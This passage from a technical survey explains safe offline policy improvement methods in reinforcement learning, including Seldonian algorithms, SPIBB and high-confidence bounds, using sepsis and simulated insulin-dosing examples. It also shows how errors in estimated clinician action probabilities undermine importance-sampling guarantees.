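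The mixed policy also gives up most of the benefit, so showing that it is better than current practice doesn't always take fewer patients. If each dose adds ten points to survival, the full policy gains 12 points over current practice in the two-decision example and the mixed policy gains three. For an even chance of showing an improvement, a t bound on the difference would need about 1,600 test patients for the full policy and about 750 for the mixed one. If instead one dose does nothing and two add 20 points, the full policy still gains 12 points and needs about 1,600 patients, but the mixed policy gains only 1.7 points and needs about 2,400.

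The algorithm chooses α by *cross-validation* within the search set. It divides those trajectories into up to 20 parts, searches for a policy using all but one part, and scores that policy on the remaining part. It repeats this for every part and for different values of α, and keeps the α with the best total score. This procedure doesn't use the test set, so it doesn't affect the guarantee.

On mountain car, a simulated problem with an underpowered car, the version with the exact 2015 bound improved the policy with 900 trajectories but never with 50. Cross-validation reduced the number needed from 900 to 400. With 5,000 trajectories, the exact, t and bootstrap versions all found an optimal policy.

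These numbers are small enough for a hospital, but mountain car also allows very large improvements. Some of the policies the algorithm found differed in value by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sepsis policy might improve survival by two or three percentage points, and the number of patients needed scales with the inverse square of the gain.

### Daedalus, the repeated version

After adopting an improved policy, an organisation can collect new records under it and try to improve it again. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm for repeating this process Daedalus. It keeps a list of policies that have passed the test, starting with the initial policy. In each round, it uses the policy on the list with the highest estimated value to produce a fixed number of new trajectories. It adds one-fifth of them to the search set and the rest to the test set, then runs the search and test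 again. If a candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test set.

Emptying the test set wastes data, so the experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps it. The old test results influenced which policy produced the later data, and those data influence the next candidate. The weighted returns may therefore be biased when Daedalus2 tests that candidate on the old trajectories. With the exact bound, the variant's guarantee is strict only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues expected this error to be much smaller than the safety margin already built into the exact bound.

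The bootstrap version of Daedalus2 found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. Repeating the search and test also made better use of the data. With 200 mountain car trajectories, a single search and test using the t or bootstrap bound reached an average normalised return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. The improved policies generated the new trajectories, which tightened the bounds on similar policies.

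Thomas and colleagues also counted how often the algorithm wrongly passed a policy. In mountain car, the rate was below 0.6% for every version, compared with the permitted 5%. It was zero in a small navigation puzzle and an advertising simulator, though the advertising result is weaker evidence because it comes from only ten runs.

These rates apply to individual tests, and the chance of an error grows over repeated rounds. The 2015 paper put the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ, capped at 1. For a hospital that updated its policy monthly for a year with δ = 0.05, the original bound would be 10%, but the correct one is 60%. Keeping the total at 5% over the 12 rounds would require a δ of about 0.004 in each.

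The true probability may be lower than kδ. If the rounds were independent, it would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or 46% over the 12 months. But the rounds share a search set, and Thomas left open whether the lower figure holds.

### Using doubly robust estimates in the test

The search-and-test design doesn't depend on importance sampling. Jiang and Li used it on mountain car with their doubly robust estimate. They used the search set to fit both the policy and the estimate's predictions.

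The old policy in the experiment chose actions at random. Jiang and Li split the data in four proportions, learned a policy from each search set, and mixed it with the random policy in ten proportions. They scored each of the 40 candidates by its estimated value minus C standard errors, where a larger C means more caution. They then chose the candidate with the highest score, or kept the random policy if no score exceeded that policy's value.

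The doubly robust version produced much larger improvements than importance sampling, mainly because importance sampling could not accept policies very different from the random one. But nearly all the learned policies were good, so less caution gave better results, and both versions did best with none (C = 0).

Jiang and Li therefore ran a second experiment in which they made the learning step search for the *worst* policy. Both versions became less safe as C decreased. With 5,000 trajectories and the same C, the doubly robust version was at least as safe as importance sampling. This is good evidence that the doubly robust estimator's gains don't come from taking extra risk. It doesn't establish a 95% guarantee, because the bounds relied on a normal approximation and choosing the highest of 40 scores without a correction reintroduces the multiple-testing problem.

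### Seldonian algorithms

The 2015 algorithm protects a single number, the value. If the reward is survival, a policy that saves lives but damages kidneys can pass. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a more general framework in which users name the outcomes they want to avoid. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

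Pr[g(policy returned from data D) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ

for each unwanted outcome, where g is positive when a policy makes that outcome worse. Each outcome can have its own δ. As in the definition of a lower bound, only the data are random. Subject to these constraints, the algorithm tries to find the policy with the highest value.

In reinforcement learning, the user defines g by giving a second score to each trajectory. To protect patients' kidneys, a clinician could score a trajectory −1 if the patient's kidneys failed and 0 if they did not. Then

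g(π) = (rate of kidney failure under π) − (rate of kidney failure under current practice)

The clinician only has to recognise kidney failure in a record, while the algorithm's designer must work out from the data which policies would cause more of it. The 2015 algorithm is the special case of this framework in which the only unwanted outcome is a lower policy value.

With separate constraints, the user doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct from an ordinary reward for kidney failure. A penalty that is too small has little effect, and even a well-chosen one doesn't guarantee anything, because an algorithm with limited data can return a policy that does badly on that reward. The framework does not cover harms the user never thought of.

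In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier version of the work, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) allow approximate bounds such as Student's t. They call algorithms that use these bounds *quasi-Seldonian*, and these are much like the semi-safe algorithms of 2015. They also say an algorithm must be able to return "no solution found". This works well in medicine, where existing treatment can continue, but less well where no existing policy is acceptable.

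### The simulated insulin experiment

The 2019 paper applies the framework to type 1 diabetes, in which the body does not make enough insulin. Many patients inject insulin before meals, using a formula to calculate the dose:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

CF is how much one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose, and CR is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers. Someone with a CF of 50 and a CR of 10 who is 100 milligrams per decilitre above target and about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate would inject 100/50 + 60/10 = 8 units. The best CF and CR differ from person to person. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which does damage over years, while too much can cause confusion, coma or death within hours.

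The algorithm had to improve CF and CR for one person without making low blood glucose more common. Thomas and colleagues used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials of such treatments. Each trajectory was one day in the life of a simulated adult, with three meals of random sizes at random times. The return penalised glucose levels that were too high or too low. The constraint used a second score that penalised only low levels, with especially large penalties for dangerously low ones.

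The design avoids the product of importance weights that makes long sepsis trajectories difficult to evaluate. The computer draws CF and CR at random at the start of the day and keeps them until the end. A "policy" in this experiment is a probability distribution for that draw, so each day has only one weight, however many meals it includes. Suppose the old policy draws CR uniformly between 5 and 15 and a new one would draw it uniformly between 8 and 12. Each day with a CR in the narrower range has a weight of 2.5, and every other day has a weight of zero. These weights are exact because the computer drew from a recorded distribution, whereas sepsis records contain no such draw.

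This algorithm starts with a short list of l candidates and tests all of them on the same days, without splitting the data. For each unwanted outcome, it calculates a lower bound on every candidate's score and an upper bound on the old policy's score, each with an error rate of δ/(l + 1) to correct for testing several candidates. A candidate is acceptable if its lower bound is at least as high as the old policy's upper bound. The algorithm returns the acceptable candidate with the highest estimated value. Unlike a fixed minimum, the upper bound allows for uncertainty about current practice. With nine candidates and δ = 0.05, each bound has an error rate of 0.005. With 500 candidates the bounds would be very loose, so this version is practical only when the user already has a few ideas for improvement.

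In 200 trials, Thomas and colleagues compared the Seldonian algorithm with an ordinary one that estimated every policy's value by importance sampling and returned the one with the highest estimate. The ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made low blood glucose more common, although its reward penalised low glucose. The Seldonian algorithm never did, because it kept the old policy until it had enough evidence to change it. It found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

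With no errors in 200 trials, we can be 95% confident that the error rate for this simulated person was below about 1.5%. Thomas and colleagues report that the approach also worked for all ten adults in the simulator. The guarantee covers one person's average day, so it is more personal than a guarantee about average survival across a hospital.

The method requires the days to be independent, which is doubtful for real people. The paper notes that repeated episodes of low glucose make a person less able to notice later ones, and an illness can affect glucose for a week. The bounds are also based on Student's t, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian. Thomas and colleagues write that they did not intend it for direct clinical use. The dose formula also ignores insulin still active from earlier injections. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on people.

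### Copying the old policy where data are thin

The methods so far accept or reject a policy as a whole, even if it would improve treatment for common kinds of patient but make poorly supported changes for rare ones. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduces a method, SPIBB, that checks separately for each state and action whether there is enough evidence to make a change. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the old policy, not resampling patients.

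The analyst chooses a threshold N and counts how many times each action was taken in each state. If an action was taken fewer than N times in a state, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability of choosing it there. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest predicted return among those taken at least N times. Suppose clinicians treating 200 patients in the same state chose four doses 100, 60, 30 and 10 times, and N is 20. The rarest dose keeps its probability of 0.05, and whichever of the other three has the highest predicted return gets the remaining 0.95.

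The predictions come from a model fitted to the records, as in fitted Q evaluation. Changing the policy in one state changes the predicted returns in earlier states, so the algorithm recalculates the predictions and reallocates the probabilities until nothing changes. It doesn't run a final test on separate data. If every count is below N, it returns the old policy.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the old one's, where

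ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)] − estimated gain

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, V_max is the largest possible return, and γ is the discount factor. The estimated gain is the model's estimate of the difference in value between the two policies.

This guarantee is far too loose to be useful for a realistic sepsis problem. With 100 states, 25 actions, returns of at most 1, a 5% discount per step and δ = 0.05, a threshold of 20 makes the first term about 227, although survival can fall by at most 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would require a threshold of about 400 million. The 19,275 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study would supply only about 350,000 records in total, even with 18 steps each.

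The practical case for SPIBB therefore rests on experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets for each setting and measured the average result over the worst 1% of runs. In a 25-position grid, an ordinary learning algorithm improved the policy on average but occasionally produced a disastrous one, sometimes even from a large dataset. The old policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and the algorithm overestimated those that happened to turn out well. SPIBB was safe except with a low threshold and only ten trajectories.

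The 2015 search-and-test method was also nearly safe in the grid but improved the policy much less. Laroche and colleagues ran it with δ = 0.9, the setting that worked best for it, so it gave no meaningful confidence in even this modest improvement. In randomly generated problems where the old policy was already very good, only SPIBB was safe in its worst cases, allowing for the small losses that its theory permits. SPIBB was too cautious when the old policy was poor and the dataset was small.

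Because SPIBB copies the old policy for rare actions, it must keep giving a dose at the same rate even if clinicians gave it only three times and all three patients died. A variant can reduce the probability of a rare action but not increase it. This variant has no guarantee of improvement, but it was safer than the original in most of the experiments. It would need care with hospital data, because clinicians may reserve a rare treatment for patients who are likely to die anyway.

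A sharp threshold also treats 19 records and 21 records very differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a limit on the total change in each state:

Σ over actions of e(s,a) × |π(a|s) − b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s,a) is the possible error in the model for that action, which is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. For the same share of the limit ε, the probability of choosing an action with 1,000 records can therefore change about ten times as much as that of an action with ten. In simulations, this version found significantly better policies than earlier methods.

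Two later papers combine a fallback with other safeguards. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a learned policy abstain for some people, in which case the old policy applies. The algorithm splits the data so that it can also calculate a lower bound on the improvement. In more than 2,000 repetitions on artificial data, it returned a worse policy at most 5% of the time. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a "shield" that uses the records to rule out actions likely to lead to states the user has marked as unsafe. Shielding improved average and worst-case results, especially with little data.

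Most of the theory still applies only to problems with a finite number of states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends it to neural networks, but its algorithm learns by trying out each new policy, which a hospital could not allow.

### Protecting several outcomes at once

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, combine the soft version of SPIBB with the Seldonian idea of separate constraints. The user lists several rewards, such as survival and kidney function, and gives each a weight. The algorithm maximises the weighted total but accepts a change only if the fitted model predicts no loss on any single reward. In each state, the new action probabilities must satisfy

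Σ over actions of π(a|s) × [Q̂ₖ(s,a) − V̂ₖ(s)] ≥ 0 for every reward k

where Q̂ₖ(s,a) is the predicted return on reward k if clinicians take action a and then continue as before, and V̂ₖ(s) is the prediction if they follow current practice throughout. A user who chooses the weights badly may get a less useful policy, but the constraints still protect each outcome. Putting a constraint only on the weighted total would not, because a large gain in one outcome could hide a loss in another.

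With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on each reward is at most ε × V_max / (1 − γ) from any starting state. This guarantee covers every kind of patient that the states distinguish, not just the average value across patients. But with returns of at most 1 and a 5% discount per step, limiting the loss to two percentage points requires ε = 0.001, which allows very little change to the policy unless an action has a very large number of records.

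Satija and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with safety hazards, where it needed less data than existing approaches. They also used critical-care records to learn a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, and report that the method was effective. The sepsis result is harder to interpret because, unlike in the grid, they could not run the new policy and observe the results.

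### What each method guarantees and needs to know

| Method | What it limits | Baseline | What it needs to know about the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 search and test | Probability of returning a policy whose value is below a minimum | A number that the user chooses, often an estimate of current performance | Probability of each recorded action |
| Seldonian insulin algorithm | Probability of making a named outcome worse (approximate) | The old policy's score on that outcome, estimated with an upper bound | Distribution from which the computer drew each day's settings |
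| SPIBB | Probability of losing more than ζ in value | The old policy itself | Probability of each action in every state where the new policy copies it |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | Probability of losing more than a set margin on any reward, from any state | The old policy itself | Probability of each action in every state |

Laroche and colleagues consider it more natural to assume that the analyst knows the old policy than that they know its exact performance, since the aim is to improve that policy. The assumption holds for a computer program or a written protocol. Nearly the opposite is true in a hospital, where the survival rate is easy to estimate but nobody has written down the policy.

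For long stays, the data needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. SPIBB's margin grows only in proportion to the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), because it relies on a fitted model instead of a product of weights. But like fitted Q evaluation, SPIBB is unreliable when the state leaves out an earlier dose that matters. Its count threshold does not prevent this, because observing a state and action many times does not correct the error caused by the missing dose.

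Errors in the clinicians' estimated probabilities also affect importance sampling and SPIBB differently. Suppose clinicians choose an action 2% of the time, but the analyst estimates 1%. Importance sampling divides by the estimate, so every patient who received the action counts twice as much as they should at that decision, and several such errors in one stay multiply. SPIBB copies the estimate, so the new policy chooses the action one percentage point less often than clinicians do. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) proved that SPIBB can keep a guarantee relative to the true old policy even when the analyst estimates that policy from the records. In their simulations, using the estimate instead of the true probabilities reduced performance only slightly.

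## When clinicians' action probabilities must be estimated

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues derived an exact bound for trajectories labelled with the policy that produced them. A website's software can store that label, but a hospital record shows the dose and not the policy used to choose it, so the analyst has to estimate the action probabilities, b(a|s), from how clinicians treated similar patients.

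### Turning recorded treatments into probabilities

The simplest estimate is a proportion. If clinicians treated 200 patients in the same state and gave 10 of them a high dose, the estimated probability of that dose is 10/200 = 0.05. Such estimates are imprecise for rare treatments. The same clinicians could easily have given the high dose to 7 or 13 patients by chance. For a new policy that always gives the high dose, the ratio of its probability to the clinicians' estimated probability would then be about 29 or 15 instead of 20.

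When the clinicians' policy is unknown, *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* estimates it from the proportion of times clinicians chose each action in a given state, calculated separately at each step. Its guarantee then requires that a single policy produced all the records and that these proportions approach that policy's true probabilities as the data grow.

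When the state includes dozens of measurements, almost no two patients have the same state, so analysts train a model to predict the treatment from the patient's condition. Common choices are logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. A *nearest-neighbour* model finds the most similar patients in the records and estimates the probability of each treatment as the proportion of them who received it.

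*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson et al., 2025) models doctors' choices among eight treatment options for rheumatoid arthritis. Patients usually stay on a drug that works, so a single decision tree relied mostly on the previous treatment and repeated many of the same rules for each drug. The paper therefore uses two trees, one for the probability that a patient switches and one for the treatment that a switching patient receives. If the probability of switching is 0.1 and 40% of switches are to drug B, the probability of a switch to B is 0.04 and that of no change is 0.9.

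### Why calibration matters more than correct labels

Importance sampling needs accurate probabilities for clinicians' actions, but people often judge a classifier by how often its top prediction is right. Suppose clinicians give dose A to 60% of patients in some state and dose B to the rest. A model that predicts A with probability 0.6 and a model that predicts A with probability 0.99 are both right 60% of the time, because A is the top prediction of both. But for a patient who received B, an analyst using the second model would divide by 0.01 instead of 0.4, making the weight 40 times too large after a single decision.

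A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among patients for whom it predicts a 0.3 probability of treatment, about 30% receive it. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) points out that the true probabilities are automatically calibrated, and the aim is to make the estimated ones calibrated too.

The *expected calibration error*, a common summary of calibration, is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports errors of 0.157 for its model of which tool an automated coach used and 0.050 for its model of the coach's style. The study multiplies the two probabilities but evaluates each turn of a conversation separately, so the errors do not build up across turns.

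A model of clinicians' action probabilities can be calibrated overall and still bias the estimate of a new policy's value. Suppose half of patients are mildly ill and 90% of them survive, while the other half are severely ill and 50% survive. Clinicians decide once whether to give each patient a drug that has no effect on survival, and they give it to 30% of mild patients and 10% of severe ones. A model that ignores severity predicts 20% for everyone, which matches the overall frequency. For a new policy that gives every patient the drug with probability 0.8, the importance weights average 1, as they should, so the usual check of their average does not reveal the error. But mild patients get too much weight, and the estimated survival rate is 0.775 instead of 0.70.

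Sorting patients into broad groups can build this error into the data. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove that, for a single decision, merging patients is harmless only if they all have the same ratio of new to old probability for each treatment. Here the ratio for the drug is 2.7 for mild patients and 8 for severe ones. If the records did not distinguish the two groups, the policy's survival rate could be uncertain by as much as 41 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' formula, even with unlimited patients and known probabilities for each group.

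### How small errors multiply

Suppose the true probability of the recorded treatment is 0.5 at each of 20 decisions, but the model estimates 0.45. Each ratio is too large by a factor of 0.5/0.45, so the weight, which is the product of the 20 ratios, is too large by a factor of (0.5/0.45)²⁰, or about 8.2. If the model estimates 0.55 instead, the weight is about 15% of its correct size.

The treatment probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a model that underestimates the probability of one treatment must overestimate that of at least one other. The direction of the error in the new policy's estimated value therefore depends on which treatments the policy favours. If the model underestimates the probability of those treatments, the estimated value and its lower bound are both too high.

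In the running example with no drug effect, suppose the model estimates clinicians' probability of giving the drug as 0.18 instead of 0.2. The estimated value then averages 0.82, although the true value is 0.70. With 1,000 patients, the 95% t bound exceeds the true value in about 30% of batches, compared with about 3% when the probabilities are correct.

The analyst cannot tell from the result that anything is wrong. The weights average about 1.17 instead of 1, but with 1,000 patients chance could easily produce that average. Adding data from more patients makes the bound less reliable, because the sampling error shrinks and the bias does not. With 10,000 patients the bound is typically about 0.77, and it is too high in almost every batch. At that size the average weight would probably reveal this error, but not one like that in the example of mild and severe patients.

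Exact inequalities don't protect against errors in the estimated action probabilities either. Their 95% confidence level accounts only for chance variation in which patients enter the records, and it holds only if the expected weighted return is no more than V(π).

When the model underestimates how likely clinicians were to choose a treatment, that treatment can look better than it is. A search for the best policy tends to favour such treatments, which adds to the error. Testing the chosen policy on different patients normally removes the bias from picking a policy that did well by chance, but it repeats the model's error if the test uses probabilities from the same model.

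### When clinicians have different habits

Hospital records combine the decisions of many clinicians. Suppose each patient has the same clinician for two decisions, and half of the clinicians always give a drug while the other half never do. Half of patients receive the drug at each decision, so a model fitted to each decision separately estimates a probability of 0.5 both times. For a policy of always treating, a patient who received both doses then gets a weight of 1/0.5 × 1/0.5 = 4. The correct weight is 2, because half of all patients received both doses. If 70% survive regardless of treatment, the estimated survival rate is 0.5 × 4 × 0.7 = 1.4, twice the true value. Over 18 decisions, the weight would be about 262,000 instead of 2.

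Including past actions among the predictors repairs this. If a patient received the drug at the first decision, the clinician must be one who always gives it, so the estimated probability at the second decision is 1. The weight becomes 1/0.5 × 1/1 = 2. More generally, each probability should depend on all the patient's earlier states and treatments. The product is then the probability of the whole course of treatment across the mix of clinicians. (This still assumes that the records contain whatever determined which patients saw which clinicians.)

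An estimated survival rate of 140% is obviously wrong, but smaller differences between clinicians cause errors that are harder to notice. Suppose each patient has the same clinician for both decisions, and half of the clinicians give the drug with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.3. The pooled probability is 0.2, as in the running example, but 5% of patients receive the drug twice instead of 4%. For the policy that gives the drug with probability 0.8, the estimate averages 0.80 instead of 0.70. If a randomly chosen clinician made each decision, the pooled 0.2 would be correct. An intensive care unit with changing shifts is somewhere between these two cases.

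Feng and colleagues note that when records mix several policies, a single behaviour policy may not exist. But differences between clinicians are also useful, because if every clinician followed the same fixed rule, the records would contain nothing about the alternatives. Matsson and colleagues rely on these differences. If the state contains every influence on both treatment and outcome, the remaining differences in treatment among similar patients reflect clinicians' habits, and comparing those patients is fair.

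### Evidence from sepsis records

Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, provided early evidence of how much these errors matter. They used a simulated map on which an agent chose among five moves at each of 15 steps. They knew the true behaviour policy, so they could compare weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimates based on true and estimated probabilities. An average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50%.

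They then estimated clinicians' policy from sepsis records, with 25 dose combinations and a state that included the previous three time steps. The table shows the share of probability that each model assigned to the wrong treatments, judged against a reference. Severity is the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure on which higher scores are worse.

| Severity (SOFA score) | Neural network | Approximate nearest-neighbour model |
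|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.213 | 0.129 |
| 5–9 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| 10–13 | 0.399 | 0.210 |
| 14–23 | 0.426 | 0.199 |

The neural network assigned about 43% of its probability to the wrong treatments for the sickest patients, for whom there were fewer records. Some of its predictions were confident and wrong. Logistic regression and random forests had errors between 0.21 and 0.36.

The comparison probably makes the nearest-neighbour model look better than it is, because the reference is also a nearest-neighbour estimate. Nobody knows the clinicians' true probabilities, so Raghu and colleagues estimated them from the treatments given to the 150 most similar patients in a separate test set. This estimate is noisy enough that if clinicians spread their choices evenly over ten treatments, even a perfect model would appear to have an error of about 0.1.

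Another of their experiments did not depend on this reference. They divided the patients into two groups, treated the clinicians' policy in one group as the new policy, and estimated its value from the other group. The average return in the first group approximated the correct value. With a random split, the mean squared error of WIS was 2.48 with the nearest-neighbour model and 4.04 with the neural network. In a harder test, one group contained only patients who never received vasopressors, and the errors were 2.04 and 4.65.

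With a weighted doubly robust estimate, the choice of model made almost no difference because the predicted returns dominated the estimate. The errors were 2.04 and 2.02 in the random division and 3.90 for both models in the harder test. In the random division, the predicted returns alone had an error of only 0.177, so importance weighting made the result much worse, even though the two policies were nearly the same.

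### Estimating the probabilities from the same patients

In simulations, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that replacing the true action probabilities with estimates from the same trajectories often reduced the error of importance sampling.

The unlucky batch in which 50 of 1,000 patients received the drug twice, instead of 40, shows why. With the true probabilities, those 50 count as 800 patients instead of 640. An analyst who estimates the probabilities from this batch, letting the probability of the second treatment depend on the first, gets a 5% probability of receiving the drug twice. Each of the 50 patients' weights falls from 16 to 0.64/0.05 = 12.8, so together they count as 640. The estimated value drops from 0.86 to 0.74, as it did with WIS.

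Across batches of 1,000, this reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.083 to about 0.048, almost the same as that of a doubly robust estimate with ideal predictions. The two are close because, for a single decision, importance sampling with estimated proportions is algebraically the same as a doubly robust estimate, as Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) show in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*. In that doubly robust estimate, the predicted outcome for each treatment is the average among similar patients who received it.

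Action probabilities estimated from other patients do not correct for chance variation in the batch being evaluated. On a small navigation grid, Hanna and colleagues found that estimating the probabilities from a separate dataset gave large errors when there were few trajectories. With more data, the results only approached those from the true probabilities. Combining the two datasets helped somewhat once there was enough data, but using only the trajectories being evaluated worked best.

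The benefit was less consistent with neural networks. Estimated probabilities reduced the error on two simulated robot tasks with 400 trajectories, but the difference on one was not statistically significant. The network that best predicted new actions did not always give the best value estimate. Early in training, the network assigned too little probability to the recorded actions, so the estimated value was too high. With further training, it fitted those actions too closely and the estimate became too low. Stopping training too soon could therefore accidentally raise a lower bound on the policy's value.

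These results are compatible with those from sepsis records. Estimating the action probabilities from the same patients helps when the model can represent the true policy and its errors mostly reflect chance differences in who received which treatment. Hanna and colleagues proved that, as data accumulate, the estimate then approaches the true value and its variance is no higher than it would be with the true probabilities. But the estimate is biased in small samples, and if the model cannot represent how clinicians behave, adding patients does not remove the resulting error.

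It is also difficult to choose how much history the estimated probabilities should depend on. Zhou and colleagues prove that using a longer history reduces the variance of importance sampling in large samples, even if the true policy ignores that history, but it increases the bias in small samples. Their limit on the remaining error contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If each ratio can be as large as 4, that factor is about 5 × 10²¹ for 18 decisions, which makes the limit too large to be useful for a long hospital stay. Yet when records pool different clinicians, the probabilities must depend on the full history to avoid the wrong weights. Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing the length by balancing the estimated variance against a penalty for longer histories, but this does not produce a confidence bound.

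### Why the exact bounds no longer apply

Thomas and colleagues' theorem requires independent weighted returns with expected values no greater than V(π). Estimating the probabilities from the same patients breaks the independence, because each patient's weight then depends on how clinicians treated everyone else. In the unlucky batch, the ten extra patients lowered the weight of each of the other 40 from 16 to 12.8. If every course of treatment appears in the batch, the weights in that example always add up to exactly 1,000, whereas the total would vary if the weights varied independently.

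An analyst can restore independence by estimating the probabilities from separate patients, so that the probabilities are fixed before the test begins. But if the estimates are wrong, the weighted returns no longer average V(π), and the exact bound applies to a different quantity.

The bound remains valid if every estimated probability is at least as high as the true one, because then no weight is too large. An analyst could therefore calculate an upper limit on each probability from one set of patients and use those limits to calculate the bound from another set.

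In the running example, data from 1,000 separate patients would give upper limits of about 0.22 on the probability of giving the drug and 0.82 on the probability of withholding it. If the analyst divides the permitted 5% error equally between these limits and the final bound, the t bound on another 1,000 patients falls from 0.56 to about 0.46. The reduction is much larger for long stays, and over 18 decisions the same limits would lower the estimate by about three-quarters. The example also requires estimating only one probability, whereas a sepsis analyst would need reliable limits for 25 dose combinations in every state.

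### Recalibrating the weights

A less demanding remedy is to correct the model's probabilities after training. *Isotonic calibration* assumes that the model ranks patients correctly but may assign them the wrong probabilities. *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (2024) fits a rising step function that brings the predictions as close as possible to the actual treatments, coded as 1 for patients who received the drug and 0 for the others. If the model predicts between 0.05 and 0.10 for 40 patients, and eight of them received the drug, the correction might change all 40 predictions to 0.2.

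*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) extends this method from one decision to sequences of decisions. Like CoinDICE, the extended method uses a single ratio for each state and action instead of a product of ratios over time. The correct ratio does not appear in patient records, so the method recalibrates its estimates with a balance condition, which requires the frequency of each state and action under the new policy to equal the contribution from patients who start there plus the contribution from those who arrive from other states.

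van der Laan and Kallus prove limits on the calibration error with a finite amount of data. But their method keeps the order of the original ratios, so it cannot separate states to which the original model gave the same ratio. As with the mild and severe patients, a ratio can be right on average for a group and wrong for everyone in it.

### Bounds that allow for estimation error

*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) calculates how much estimated probabilities can weaken a guarantee when there is only one decision. The method gives a range for a new patient's outcome rather than a bound on the average outcome. The permitted rate of outcomes outside that range rises by at most the average absolute error in the weights. If the running example had only one decision, estimating the probability as 0.18 instead of 0.2 would produce an average error of about 0.09,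 so a permitted rate of 5% could rise to about 14%.

The analyst cannot calculate that error without knowing the true probabilities, so Wan and colleagues also derive a limit that assumes the true policy is on a finite list of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and ratios of at most 4, keeping the increase below five percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 500,000 patients for the estimation alone. In their simulations, the ranges achieved the intended coverage in most cases with only 1,000 observations for training and 1,000 for calibration.

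*Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the analyst specify how wrong the probabilities might be. Its method also covers one decision and gives an upper limit on a new patient's loss. It assumes that the true odds of each treatment differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor Γ. If the estimated probability of giving a drug is 0.2 and Γ is 1.5, the true probability is between 0.14 and 0.27. For a policy that gives the drug with probability 0.8, the weight is then between 2.9 and 5.6 instead of exactly 4. The guarantee holds for any number of patients if Γ is large enough, but a larger Γ makes the limit less informative.

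For average returns over several decisions, doubly robust intervals tolerate larger estimation errors because their bias depends on the error in the weights multiplied by the error in the predicted returns. According to *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the standard theory requires both errors to shrink faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the amount of data. For N = 10,000, that rate corresponds to errors of about 0.1 each. Their product is 0.01, the same size as 1/√N, the scale of ordinary sampling error. This guarantee holds only as N grows without bound, and one dataset cannot show whether the errors are shrinking fast enough.

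Confidence sequences allow repeated checks as data arrive, but *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (2025) points out that recent off-policy versions assume known action probabilities, so they do not apply to observational studies.

Some methods, such as CoinDICE from Dai and colleagues, do not need the clinicians' action probabilities. *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (2021) gives intervals for finite samples even if the behaviour policy changes over time and depends on earlier events, so the clinicians can differ in how they treat patients. But the method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and treatment, so it has the same weakness as fitted Q evaluation when the state leaves out an earlier dose.

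Analysts can also choose a policy whose weights are less sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. Matsson and colleagues build policies from the few most common treatments in each state, keeping their relative frequencies. If the three most common treatments account for 80% of clinicians' choices, the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for all three and zero for the rest. Estimating that share as 75% instead of 80% makes the ratio only 7% too large, whereas estimating a rare treatment's probability as 5% instead of 10% doubles its ratio. A 7% overestimate of the ratio at each of 18 decisions would still roughly triple the weight.

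## When few patients were treated as the new policy recommends

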